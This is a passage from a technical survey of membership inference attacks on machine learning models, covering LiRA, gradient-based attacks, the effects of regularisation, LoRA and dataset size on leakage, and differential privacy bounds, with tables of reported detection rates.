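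The records each attack flagged are better evidence. Each attack was tested on 500 members and 500 non-members, with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of non-members. The reported rates of agreement imply that LiRA and the leave-one-out attack flagged 62 of the same members. The inverse-Hessian attack shared only 42 with LiRA and 44 with the leave-one-out attack, even though it flagged about as many members as each of them. The weights therefore seem to provide different evidence from the loss. Combining the two could also be useful, since LiRA and the inverse-Hessian attack never flagged the same non-member.

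### Access to every training step

An attacker who sees each update during training has another advantage. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients and keep their data to themselves, so a participant may see these updates. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, designed GLiR (the gradient likelihood-ratio attack used with LeakBoost) for this situation. For each training step, the attacker does the following:

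1. Compute the gradients of some similar examples, and estimate their mean and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Compute the candidate's gradient g.
3. Measure how far g is from the batch's average gradient m, using (m − g)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − g).
4. Calculate how unusual this distance would be if the candidate were not in the batch.

The attacker then combines the results over all steps. GLiR needs no shadow models, because theory supplies the distribution of the distance for non-members.

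In a batch of n examples, each member shifts the average gradient by 1/n of its deviation from the mean, while the average varies by chance with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. If the model has d trainable parameters and the example being tested is typical, combining the evidence from all directions gives a shift of about √(d/n) standard deviations. Leemann and colleagues fine-tuned the 650-parameter last layer of an image classifier on batches of 500. The predicted shift is 1.14 standard deviations, which would allow an attacker to detect about 12% of members at a 1% false positive rate after a single step.

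After a single step, the loss is a much weaker signal because it has barely changed. It also depends mainly on the directions in which gradients vary most, where one example's contribution is hardest to detect. Suppose gradients have a variance of 100 in ten of the 650 directions and 1 in the rest. Even an attacker who knew exactly how the step changed the candidate's loss would have a shift of only about 0.23 standard deviations to work with, enough to detect 1.8% of members at 1% FPR. GLiR avoids this by dividing by the covariance, which gives the low-variance directions their full weight.

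In experiments on three datasets, a LiRA-style loss attack failed completely on models trained for only five steps, while GLiR was up to ten times as reliable. The loss attack began to work on models trained for longer. GLiR gained little from seeing five steps instead of one, although the theory predicted that the shift would more than double. Each step used the whole training set and changed the model only slightly, so the later gradients mostly repeated the first.

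### Separating the attacker's advantages

Comparisons between white-box and loss attacks often mix three advantages: having the final weights, seeing the updates during training and knowing other training examples.

| Attack | Final weights | Training updates | Other training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | No | No | Not needed |
| Leave-one-out loss attack | No | No | All known |
| Self-influence | Yes | No | Not needed |
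| ImpMIA | Yes | No | Mixed into the candidate pool |
| Inverse Hessian | Yes | No | All known |
| GLiR | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

The inverse-Hessian attack differs from LiRA in both its access to weights and its knowledge of other examples. It differs from the leave-one-out attack only in its access to weights, but the leave-one-out attack was a weak control. GLiR's success after five steps shows that training updates help an attacker, but it is little evidence about attacks on a finished model. A loss attack that recorded the candidate's loss after every step might close part of the gap with GLiR, but Leemann and colleagues gave the loss attack only the final model.

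Older work has the same problem. Leino and Fredrikson point out that the gradient attack of Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr assumed that the attacker already knew a large part of the training data. Leino and Fredrikson's attack used none of that data and still outperformed the black-box attacks of the time. Their result is cleaner evidence that access to the weights helps, but it predates LiRA.

### Fine-tuned models

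The inverse-Hessian attack is hard to use on fine-tuned language models because their Hessians are so large. The Purchase-100 network has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has roughly 500 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters and a Hessian of 4.3 billion entries. For updates to 64 such matrices, the Hessian would take up about 70 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

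An attacker can avoid storing the Hessian H by using conjugate gradients, which finds H⁻¹g through repeated multiplications by H. Suri and colleagues found that this hardly changed the results on small networks, but it took 85 seconds per record. At that speed, scoring 10,000 records takes almost ten days, even for a network with 22,500 parameters.

The theory may also fit fine-tuning poorly. It assumes that SGD has run long enough to settle around a minimum, but developers often stop fine-tuning after two or three passes over the data and usually train language models with Adam instead of SGD.

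Ran and colleagues' comparison on LoRA-tuned models did not include an inverse-Hessian score. The closest score it included was MoPe, which estimates the curvature of the loss on a text but does not compare the text's gradient with those of other training texts.

*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Hessian with a single small gradient step that raises the loss on a candidate. The attack records how the loss, the raw score of the correct token and the internal activations change, and a classifier trained on known members and non-members combines these measurements. For a small step, the loss rises in proportion to the squared gradient norm, so part of the signal is the gradient size again, though the activations could add new information.

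Ranjan and colleagues tested the attack on language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions and answers, and report large gains over loss and reference-model attacks. But their non-members were either facts from after the model's pretraining or questions paired with false answers, so a classifier could learn to recognise unfamiliar or false statements without detecting membership. They also describe members' activations as changing less than non-members' in one part of the paper and more in another. A classifier trained on labelled examples could use a difference in either direction. Running the same attack on the base model, before fine-tuning, would show how much of the attack's success comes from the choice of non-members.

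## Why the signals weaken on regularised and LoRA-tuned models

Calibration corrects for an example's difficulty, but it cannot create a membership signal. If training on an example barely changes its score, the IN and OUT models score it almost identically, and adding more reference models will not help the attacker.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, put this in a formula. Suppose an attacker runs LiRA with unlimited shadow models, and an example's scores follow normal distributions with means μ_in and μ_out and the same standard deviation σ. If μ_in is the higher mean, the chance of detecting the example is

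TPR = Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/σ − z),

where z again depends only on the chosen FPR. The attacker has already removed everything that calibration can remove, so only the gap between the two means, relative to their spread, still matters.

| Gap divided by spread | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 57% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 0.2% |

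The first row is the earlier example of exact calibration, in which membership lowered the loss by 0.5 and training noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. If a different training recipe cut the effect of membership to 0.1, the same attack would perform as shown in the third row. It would still beat the raw loss, which would detect 0.14% of members at 0.1% FPR, but neither would be much use.

### How regularisation narrows the gap

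Developers regularise models mainly to improve their performance on new data, but the techniques also limit how closely a model can fit any one training example.

Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of images, so exactly the same image rarely appears twice. One form, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If a picture is 70% cat and 30% truck, the model cannot bring its loss on that picture close to zero by becoming certain of either label. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one combination of units that responds to a single image. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which limits the large output scores that very confident predictions need. Early stopping ends training before further passes fit the members more closely.

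For a given step size η, freezing parameters also reduces how much a small gradient step on an example lowers its loss. The loss falls by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient for the trained parameters only, so each frozen parameter removes a term from ‖g‖².

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues varied these techniques on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows LiRA's detection rate at 0.1% FPR when it uses a single variance for all images. The starting recipe flips and shifts the images and blanks out a square in each.

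| Training recipe | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and shifts only | 93.0% | 714 | 8.5% |
| Starting recipe | 93.8% | 26 | 5.9% |
| Starting recipe, 10% dropout | 92.8% | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| Starting recipe, 50% dropout | 90.0% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| Starting recipe, 10 times the weight decay | 92.2% | 2.1 | 1.4% |
| Starting recipe, 100 times the weight decay | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
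| Flips, shifts, rotation, colour changes, CutMix | 93.7% | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| The same with 10% dropout and twice the weight decay | 93.2% | 1.4 | 1.2% |

Stronger augmentation cut detection of training members by two thirds while barely reducing accuracy. Heavy dropout cut detection further but lowered accuracy by nearly four points. The network with the strongest weight decay had learned almost nothing, so it leaked no membership information.

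### LiRA on well-regularised classifiers

For their main tests, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained 256 models for each dataset and recipe, and included each example in the training data of 128 of them. They attacked each model in turn, using the others as shadow models. The baseline recipe came from LiRA's original evaluation. The regularised recipe for images added rotation, colour changes, CutMix, 10% dropout and, on the CIFAR datasets, more weight decay. A third recipe combined strong regularisation with transfer learning, fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network for five epochs. The table shows detection by online LiRA at 0.1% FPR.

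| Dataset | Baseline | Regularised | Regularised and pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Purchase-100 | 4.5% | 0.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | 0.27% | – | 0.11% |

On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with regularisation and to 97.0% with pretraining, so the lower leakage came with no loss of accuracy.

The fall to 0.5% somewhat overstates the protection, partly because the pretrained models also had a different architecture. When the researchers kept the original architecture, detection was 0.8%. The result also depends on how the attack estimates variance. Estimating a separate variance for each image worked best on the baseline models, but a single variance worked better on the others, detecting 3.5% with regularisation and 0.8% with pretraining. With the stronger version used for each set of models, detection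 on CIFAR-10 fell about twelvefold instead of twentyfold.

Early stopping alone did not protect the baseline models from membership inference. Their average loss on CIFAR-10 was still 0.003 on training images and 0.227 on test images. The stopping rule was based on accuracy on held-out images, which does not necessarily fall as a model becomes more confident on its training images.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues propose the ratio of these two losses as a warning sign that can be computed without running an attack. The ratio was 71 for the baseline and below 2 for both other recipes. Across 41 configurations, it had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

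The ratio works well for identifying badly overfitted models, but a low ratio is poor evidence that a model is safe. The Purchase-100 baseline had a ratio of only 1.70 and leaked 4.5% of its members, more than the regularised CIFAR-10 models with a ratio of 1.88. Very high ratios also exaggerate differences in leakage, because dividing by a training loss close to zero gives a very large number. In the earlier table, the ratio fell from 714 to 26 while detection fell only from 8.5% to 5.9%.

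### Thresholds from shadow models

The detection rates so far use thresholds set on the target's own members and non-members, but an outsider has to set them on shadow models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found the threshold that would give the intended FPR on each shadow model, then applied the median of these thresholds to the target. The table gives the results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10.

| Recipe | Intended FPR | Members detected | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
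|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 0.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.1% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |
| Baseline | 0.001% | 4.0% | 99% | 95% |
| Regularised | 0.001% | 0.2% | 91% | 67% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.001% | 0.08% | 71% | 49% |

Precision at the stricter FPR of 0.001% was 100% for every recipe when thresholds were set on the target itself, but this means little because the threshold had to exclude every non-member. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is only 0.25 images.

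On the regularised models, the actual FPR averaged 0.033% instead of 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.466% across targets. A single target with an FPR of about 7.5% could produce both numbers. The threshold therefore probably worked on nearly all the models and failed badly on one, but an attacker with only one target could not tell whether the threshold had failed on it.

Using a single variance largely avoided this failure. The actual FPR was then 0.002%, and precision at 1% members rose from 67% to 80% on the regularised models and from 49% to 59% on the pretrained ones.

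Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that low precision gives a flagged person plausible deniability. That is a reasonable defence against an accusation, but if 1% of candidates are members and an attack has a precision of 49%, a flagged person is 49 times as likely to be a member as a candidate picked at random. The researchers accept that a list of flagged people could still guide further investigation.

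### Lists that change between training runs

An auditor might want a list of the most exposed examples, to remove or protect them. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested whether such a list is stable by repeating the whole procedure 12 times on regularised CIFAR-10 models, changing only the random seed. An image went on a run's list if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

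At an intended FPR of 0.001%, any two lists shared about half of their combined images. Of the 4,833 images that appeared on at least one list across all 12 runs, 367 (7.6%) appeared on every list. Adding four more runs with different settings reduced this share to 2.5%.

The lenient rule explains part of the disagreement, because one lucky detection in 128 puts an image on the list. Requiring five detections doubled agreement across the 12 runs to 15.4%.

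Rankings were more stable. The researchers ranked images by how much their likelihood ratios differed between IN and OUT models, and the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in one run stayed in the top 6%. An auditor who protects a broader group than the attack flags would therefore miss fewer of the exposed examples.

This instability does not make a particular released model safer, because the attacker works with one fixed set of weights. If the attacker can tell from those weights that an image was in the training data, the image remains exposed even if training with another seed would have hidden it.

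### More examples per class

The size of the private dataset also affects the gap. Tobaben and colleagues ran LiRA on pretrained image classifiers whose developers train only the last layer, and found that detection fell as the number of examples per class, S, increased:

log(TPR − FPR) = −β_S log S − β_0,

where β_S and β_0 are constants fitted to the results. The fitted curve also predicted results well for a different pretrained network and for other ways of fine-tuning.

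They derived the same law from a simplified classifier that stores the average feature vector of each class and scores an example by its inner product with that average. In a class of S examples, adding one moves the average by about 1/S of that example's distance from the class centre, so the gap between IN and OUT scores shrinks as 1/S. The average also varies with which other examples are in the class, but this spread shrinks only as 1/√S. The gap divided by the spread therefore falls as 1/√S. For large S, the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, falls at the same rate, so quadrupling the number of examples per class halves it.

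Protecting unusual examples takes far more examples per class. In this model, the ratio of gap to spread is larger for examples far from their class centre, and an example with ten times the ratio of another needs a hundred times as many examples per class for the same protection. In the experiments, detection of the most exposed example fell more slowly than average detection, and Tobaben and colleagues estimate that protecting the most exposed examples adequately would take an extremely large dataset. They also warn that the gap may not vanish at all in larger networks trained from scratch.

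Language models show a similar decline. When Ilić and colleagues enlarged the training set of a LoRA-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10,000 to 250,000 texts, the AUC of their error-position attack, EZ-MIA, fell from 0.870 to 0.724, and the AUC of the base-calibrated loss fell from 0.684 to 0.595.

### Regularising LoRA models

Ran and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-2 models tuned with LoRA. The table gives the AUC of their strongest attack calibrated with the base model, with the average loss on held-out text in brackets.

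| Dropout | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (default) | 0.765 (1.098) | 0.721 (1.041) | 0.775 (0.950) |
| 85% | 0.686 (1.096) | 0.663 (1.042) | 0.736 (0.955) |
| 95% | 0.610 (1.098) | 0.611 (1.043) | 0.691 (0.959) |
| 99% | 0.553 (1.108) | 0.543 (1.050) | 0.602 (0.970) |

The frozen base model keeps working under 95% dropout, which would cripple most networks, because the dropout affects only the LoRA correction. On AG News, held-out loss did not change, so the model had learned the task equally well. The difference between held-out and training loss shrank from 0.059 to 0.014, so the model fitted its training examples less closely, and the AUC fell by 0.155.

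Ran and colleagues concluded that weight decay does not work for LoRA after finding that settings from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed the AUC by less than 0.01. Their settings were probably too weak to support that conclusion. Their optimiser multiplies the weights by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay at every step. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and the strongest decay, weight decay would shrink the weights by less than 2% in total over 1,875 steps of training on AG News. The image classifiers of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.1, so the same decay setting would initially shrink their weights a thousand times as much per step.

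Over ten passes of fine-tuning, held-out loss first fell and then rose, while the attacks kept improving. Stopping after about three passes, when held-out loss is near its lowest, therefore avoids the worst leakage but not all of it. On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Ilić and colleagues detected 54.1% of members at 1% FPR after one pass and 90.2% after three.

LoRA can add its correction to only some of a network's matrices, and the choice affects how well membership inference works. Each block of Llama-2 has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Two of the feed-forward matrices, called up and gate, expand the token's representation, and a third, called down, compresses it. Ran and colleagues adjusted the rank so that each choice of matrices trained roughly the same number of parameters. On AG News,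 the best attack AUC was 0.765 with every matrix included, 0.706 with gate alone and 0.585 with down alone, a range that the number of trained parameters cannot explain.

Leaving out both the up and gate matrices lowered the AUC to between 0.620 and 0.654 across the three datasets. The model performed about as well on AG News and OAsst but somewhat worse on MedQA, where it may need those matrices to store medical knowledge.

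The rank also matters. When Lu and colleagues doubled it from 32 to 64, the AUC of the raw loss rose from 0.623 to 0.661, but detection at 1% FPR fell from 3.0% to 2.2%. With so few detections the drop may be chance, but it is a reason for caution about Ran and colleagues' results, which are all AUCs. A defence that halves the distance between an AUC and 0.5 could still leave a few members easy to identify.

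### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The largest reported difference comes from Ilić and colleagues, who fine-tuned three models on XSum news articles with each method and attacked them with EZ-MIA.

| Model | Full, 1% FPR | LoRA, 1% FPR | Full, 0.1% FPR | LoRA, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

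If 1% of the pool were members, an attacker using the 0.1% threshold on Llama-2 would have 91% precision after full fine-tuning and 30% after LoRA.

Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than model size. But size clearly matters within LoRA, where detection at 1% FPR rose almost twelvefold from GPT-2 to Llama-2. One possible reason is that they used rank 16 throughout, which gives a wider model more trainable parameters. LoRA's correction to a square matrix as wide as the model's internal representation has 24,576 parameters in GPT-2 and 131,072 in Llama-2, which also has more layers.

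It is less clear whether LoRA itself prevents memorisation or these LoRA models just fitted their data less. Ilić and colleagues list the same learning rate for both methods, although developers often use a higher one for LoRA. They kept the version of each model with the lowest held-out loss but did not report the losses, so the LoRA models may have learned less overall.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, offer some evidence that the fine-tuning method affects how much a model copies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes for ten passes on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. In one set of tests, they repeated each paper up to 20 times in the training set, so the model saw it up to 200 times. With 20 copies, more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned small GPT-2 paraphrased a training paper.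 The LoRA models copied almost nothing at any size or level of repetition, and their outputs scored only slightly worse on a standard measure of overlap with reference texts.

But copying is a much stricter test than membership inference. The models wrote from an almost empty prompt, so the detector could find only text that a model produced unaided, while a membership attacker supplies the text and checks how the model scores it. Wang and Li's results are therefore compatible with AUCs above 0.7 on LoRA-tuned models. They also used one learning rate for every method and did not match the models on how well they fitted their training data.

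A fairer comparison would hold performance constant. According to Wang and Li, Mireshghallah and colleagues did this in 2022 by comparing methods at equal perplexity. Training only the output layer leaked the most, even though it updates far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, leaked less and about equally. The study did not include LoRA, but its results are evidence against the idea that training fewer parameters is enough to reduce leakage.

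The ten-pass experiment by Ran and colleagues is stronger evidence. The best AUC against their LoRA models eventually approached 1, so low-rank updates do not prevent membership inference. LoRA seems mainly to slow the fitting of individual examples. A developer who trains for longer, or with a higher rank or learning rate, will probably lose some of the protection. To find out how much of the difference on XSum would remain, someone would need to tune both methods separately and compare detection at the same held-out loss.

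### Hidden exposure and weak attacks

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that averages hide the most exposed examples, and that a defence that defeats existing attacks may still fail against one adapted to it. Both problems affect the evidence on regularised models.

On the CIFAR-10 models with regularisation and pretraining, LiRA has an AUC of 0.57. If every image had the same gap between its IN and OUT scores, that AUC would imply that LiRA could detect about 0.2% of members at 0.1% FPR. The actual rates of 0.5% and 0.8% suggest that the remaining leakage is concentrated in a minority of images.

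In 12 repeated runs on regularised models, average detection was about 3% at an intended FPR of 0.1%. The full list of detected images was unstable across runs, but in every run Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues' attack detected the same 629 of the 50,000 images in at least half of the models trained on them. Each of the 629 also had at least one false alarm across the 12 runs. Pretraining does not reliably protect such a highly exposed minority either, as Knolle and colleagues showed with their dermatology model.

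Exposure can also depend on when the model saw an example, which an average over the whole training set would hide. Lu and colleagues split a training set into ten parts and always presented them in the same order. With a constant learning rate, the last parts were the easiest to detect, because fewer later updates had overwritten them. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, exposure peaked at an earlier part and then dropped.

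Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues largely adapted their attack to the defence. They trained the shadow models with the same regularisation as the targets, so LiRA's score distributions reflected it. But they queried the models only with flipped and shifted copies of each image, while the regularised models had also trained on rotated, recoloured and mixed ones. Carlini and colleagues had found that wrong guesses about augmentation weakened LiRA more than other mismatches, so better-chosen copies might recover some of the lost signal.

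Weak attacks have made LoRA look safer than it is. Ran and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested a single attack and found LoRA-tuned models invulnerable to membership inference. On the LoRA-tuned Llama-2 that Ilić and colleagues trained on AG News, an audit using only the base-calibrated loss would have overestimated LoRA's protection, because EZ-MIA detected about twelve times as many members at 1% FPR.

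EZ-MIA detected only 1.5% of members on the LoRA-tuned GPT-2, compared with 82.6% after full fine-tuning on the same kind of text, so the LoRA model almost certainly leaks less. How much less is still unknown, because EZ-MIA ignores every token that the model predicts correctly and may miss a faint signal spread across the whole text. LiRA with shadow models tuned by the same LoRA recipe would be a stronger test, especially if the auditor reported detection separately for each example and included unusual canaries.

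## Why the signals fail on privately trained models

Regularisation and LoRA weaken the attacks that researchers have tried, but neither rules out a better attack on the most exposed examples. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of each possible outcome only slightly.

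Formally, let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. It should be far below one divided by the number of training examples, because a procedure that published each example with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0.

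### One step of private training

Most developers who want this guarantee use DP-SGD, which changes how each training step uses the gradients:

1. Draw a random batch by including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
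5. Add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights with the result.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and a batch has three examples, with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2). Their lengths are 5, 0.5 and 2, so clipping changes the first to (0.6, 0.8) and the third to (0, −1). The sum is (0.9, 0.2). Without the first example it would be (0.3, −0.6), a distance of 1 away. No example can move the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Clipping has the greatest effect on unusual examples, because they tend to have the longest gradients.

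A formula called a privacy accountant then combines the privacy loss of all the steps into one ε. More steps raise ε, while more noise or a smaller sampling probability lowers it.

### The limit on detection

To apply the definition to membership inference, let D contain the candidate and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Let S be all the models on which the attack would flag the candidate. The probability of S is then the TPR under D and the FPR under D′, so

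TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At an FPR of 0.1%, ignoring δ, ε = 1 limits the TPR to e^ε × FPR = 2.72 × 0.1% = 0.27%. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the same formula gives 298%, which has no effect because a TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the decision not to flag the candidate gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ), but at ε = 8 this still allows a TPR of 99.97%.

The same inequality limits precision. Flagging an example can multiply the odds that it is a member by at most e^ε, again ignoring δ. If 1% of candidates are members, precision can be at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 97% at ε = 8. Combining the two limits on TPR over all FPRs also gives AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1.

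These limits are loose for DP-SGD because they ignore the fact that its noise is Gaussian. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use a version called Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter, μ. It requires that telling D from D′ be at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, when both have a standard deviation of 1. The best test between those two distributions is a threshold, so

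TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

Under Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1, an attack with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most Φ(−3.09 + 1) = 1.8%. The same training procedure also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 4.4 and δ = 0.00001, but the bound from that definition, e^ε · FPR + δ, is looser, at about 8%.

The Gaussian limit has the same form as the formula for LiRA's detection rate in the previous section, with μ replacing the ratio of the gap between IN and OUT scores to their spread. Under Gaussian differential privacy, no attack can therefore do better than one with a ratio of μ. The table compares the two limits at an FPR of 0.1%, using the μ that corresponds to each ε when δ is 0.00001. The exact curve for DP-SGD differs somewhat from the Gaussian one.

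| ε | General limit on TPR | μ | Gaussian limit on TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.93 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 7.7% |

### Why no signal escapes the limit

The inequality holds for every set S of target models, so it applies however the attack works. S can be the set of models with a low loss on the candidate, a small gradient or a high calibrated score. If the attack also uses a base model or a thousand shadow models, these only affect which target models belong to S.

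The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other training example, as the inverse-Hessian attack requires, because D and D′ differ by only one example. The usual analysis of DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker sees every update, so it covers attacks on federated learning such as GLiR, provided the attacker sees the updates only after they have been clipped and noised.

Reference models still help an attacker, but only with part of the problem. The target's loss on an example depends on

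difficulty + effect of membership + ordinary training noise + injected noise.

An attacker can use reference models to estimate how difficult an example is and, by training them with DP-SGD too, how much the injected noise typically moves the score. But the attacker cannot use them to determine the specific noise drawn when the target was trained, even by averaging over more of them.

In the earlier worked example, exact calibration detected 28% of members at 0.1% FPR. If clipping reduced the effect of membership from 0.5 to 0.2 and the injected noise raised the total standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4, exact calibration would detect only 0.5% of members at the same FPR.

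### Attacks on privately fine-tuned language models

Chen and colleagues repeated their Pythia experiment on educational texts with DP-SGD and δ = 0.00001, then attacked the model with the loss ratio and WBC, their window-based vote. The table shows detection rates and, for comparison, the Gaussian limit at 1% FPR.

| ε | Perplexity | Loss ratio, 1% FPR | WBC, 1% FPR | Gaussian limit, 1% FPR | WBC, 0.1% FPR |
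|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 3.49 | 3.7% | 14.6% | None | 2.6% |
| 8 | 3.85 | 2.4% | 7.8% | 25% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 4.68 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.77 | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

At ε = 8, private training halved WBC's detection rate and raised perplexity by 10%. Chen and colleagues describe the additional protection at ε = 1 as limited, but in their results the detection rate fell from 7.8% to 1.9%. Most of the further rise in perplexity came between ε = 8 and ε = 4. Lowering ε from 4 to 1 raised perplexity by only another 2% and more than halved the detection rate.

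WBC's detection rate at ε = 1 is surprisingly close to the limit set by differential privacy. That limit allows for an attacker who knows every other training text and watches every update, while WBC uses only the finished model and its base model. Sampling error could explain part of this, since an FPR of 1% is based on about 100 false alarms, but it would be sensible to check directly whether the training code provides the intended privacy.

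Ran and colleagues trained Llama-2 with a private version of LoRA. The table gives the AUC of their best attack, with or without calibration by the base model, and the average loss on held-out text in brackets.

| ε | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.765 (1.098) | 0.721 (1.041) | 0.775 (0.950) |
| 10 | 0.539 (1.223) | 0.525 (1.080) | 0.527 (1.090) |
| 1 | 0.527 (1.256) | 0.520 (1.093) | 0.515 (1.134) |
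| 0.1 | 0.531 (1.969) | 0.510 (1.255) | 0.516 (1.473) |

In tests of this size, an AUC has to exceed about 0.535 to be clearly better than guessing, and the highest AUC among many attacks is likely to be inflated by chance. All the attacks therefore more or less failed, even at ε = 10. At that setting, perplexity rose by 13% on AG News, 4% on OAsst and 15% on MedQA. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues conclude that these drawbacks make differential privacy impractical for real deployments. Heavy dropout weakened their attacks with much smaller drawbacks, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

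Lu and colleagues used much weaker guarantees, with ε set to 10, 50 and 100. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with rank-32 LoRA for three passes and ran ten attacks. At ε = 10, the raw loss had an AUC of 0.508 and the best attack, SPV-MIA, had 0.524. At ε = 100, the best attack was their own in-context probing attack with self-perturbation, at 0.537. They reported only AUCs for this test. They also did not compare the model with a non-private version, so the results do not show how much of the protection came from DP-SGD.

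### A test that went wrong

*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest set of tests, but its attack results are hard to interpret. Its method, RLDP, trains a controller that adjusts the clipping limits and the noise during fine-tuning. The paper compares RLDP with seven other private training methods on four language models, using LoRA and values of ε from 0.5 to 8. The data were hospital records of diabetes patients, turned into paragraphs of about 400 tokens.

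How much stronger privacy raised perplexity depended strongly on the base model. With the best method other than RLDP, GPT-2's perplexity rose 43%, from 1.50 at ε = 8 to 2.14 at ε = 0.5. For Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, it rose only from 1.131 to 1.147. RLDP improved on the best alternative for every model and ε. The largest gain was on GPT-2 at ε = 0.5, where RLDP cut perplexity from 2.14 to 1.49.

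Khadangi and colleagues tested membership by splitting each record into a beginning and an ending, then scoring the average log probability of the ending. Most AUCs were between 0.33 and 0.37. The researchers present these low AUCs as a sign of privacy, but a private model should produce an AUC near 0.5. An attacker could reverse the rule, flag the examples with the highest loss as members, and get an AUC of about 0.65.

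At ε = 0.5, differential privacy limits the AUC of any attack, including the reversed one, to 0.62. Nearly all the reversed AUCs at that setting are higher. This is more likely to mean that the members and non-members differed in something besides membership, or that the scoring had a fault, than that the guarantee failed for almost every training method. The attack gave the endings an average log probability of around −3.7 on GPT-2, whereas a perplexity of 1.5 on whole held-out records corresponds to about −0.4. The AUCs also hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8. These tests are therefore weak evidence about how well private training works.

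### Why a failed attack does not make a large ε safe

Ran and colleagues found that lowering ε from 10 to 0.1 gave little extra protection. Their attacks were already close to guessing at ε = 10, so the experiment could not have shown much improvement. The guarantees still differ greatly. At an FPR of 0.1%, ε = 0.1 limits the TPR to about 0.11%, while the general formula at ε = 10 allows almost 100%.

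At ε = 100, the general guarantee is practically meaningless, yet Lu and colleagues' attacks still failed, so the protection must have come from something the guarantee does not measure. The noise and clipping may have stopped the model from fitting individual examples closely, and LoRA with a low learning rate may have prevented much of that fitting anyway. Another attack, a more unusual example or a longer training run could give a different result.

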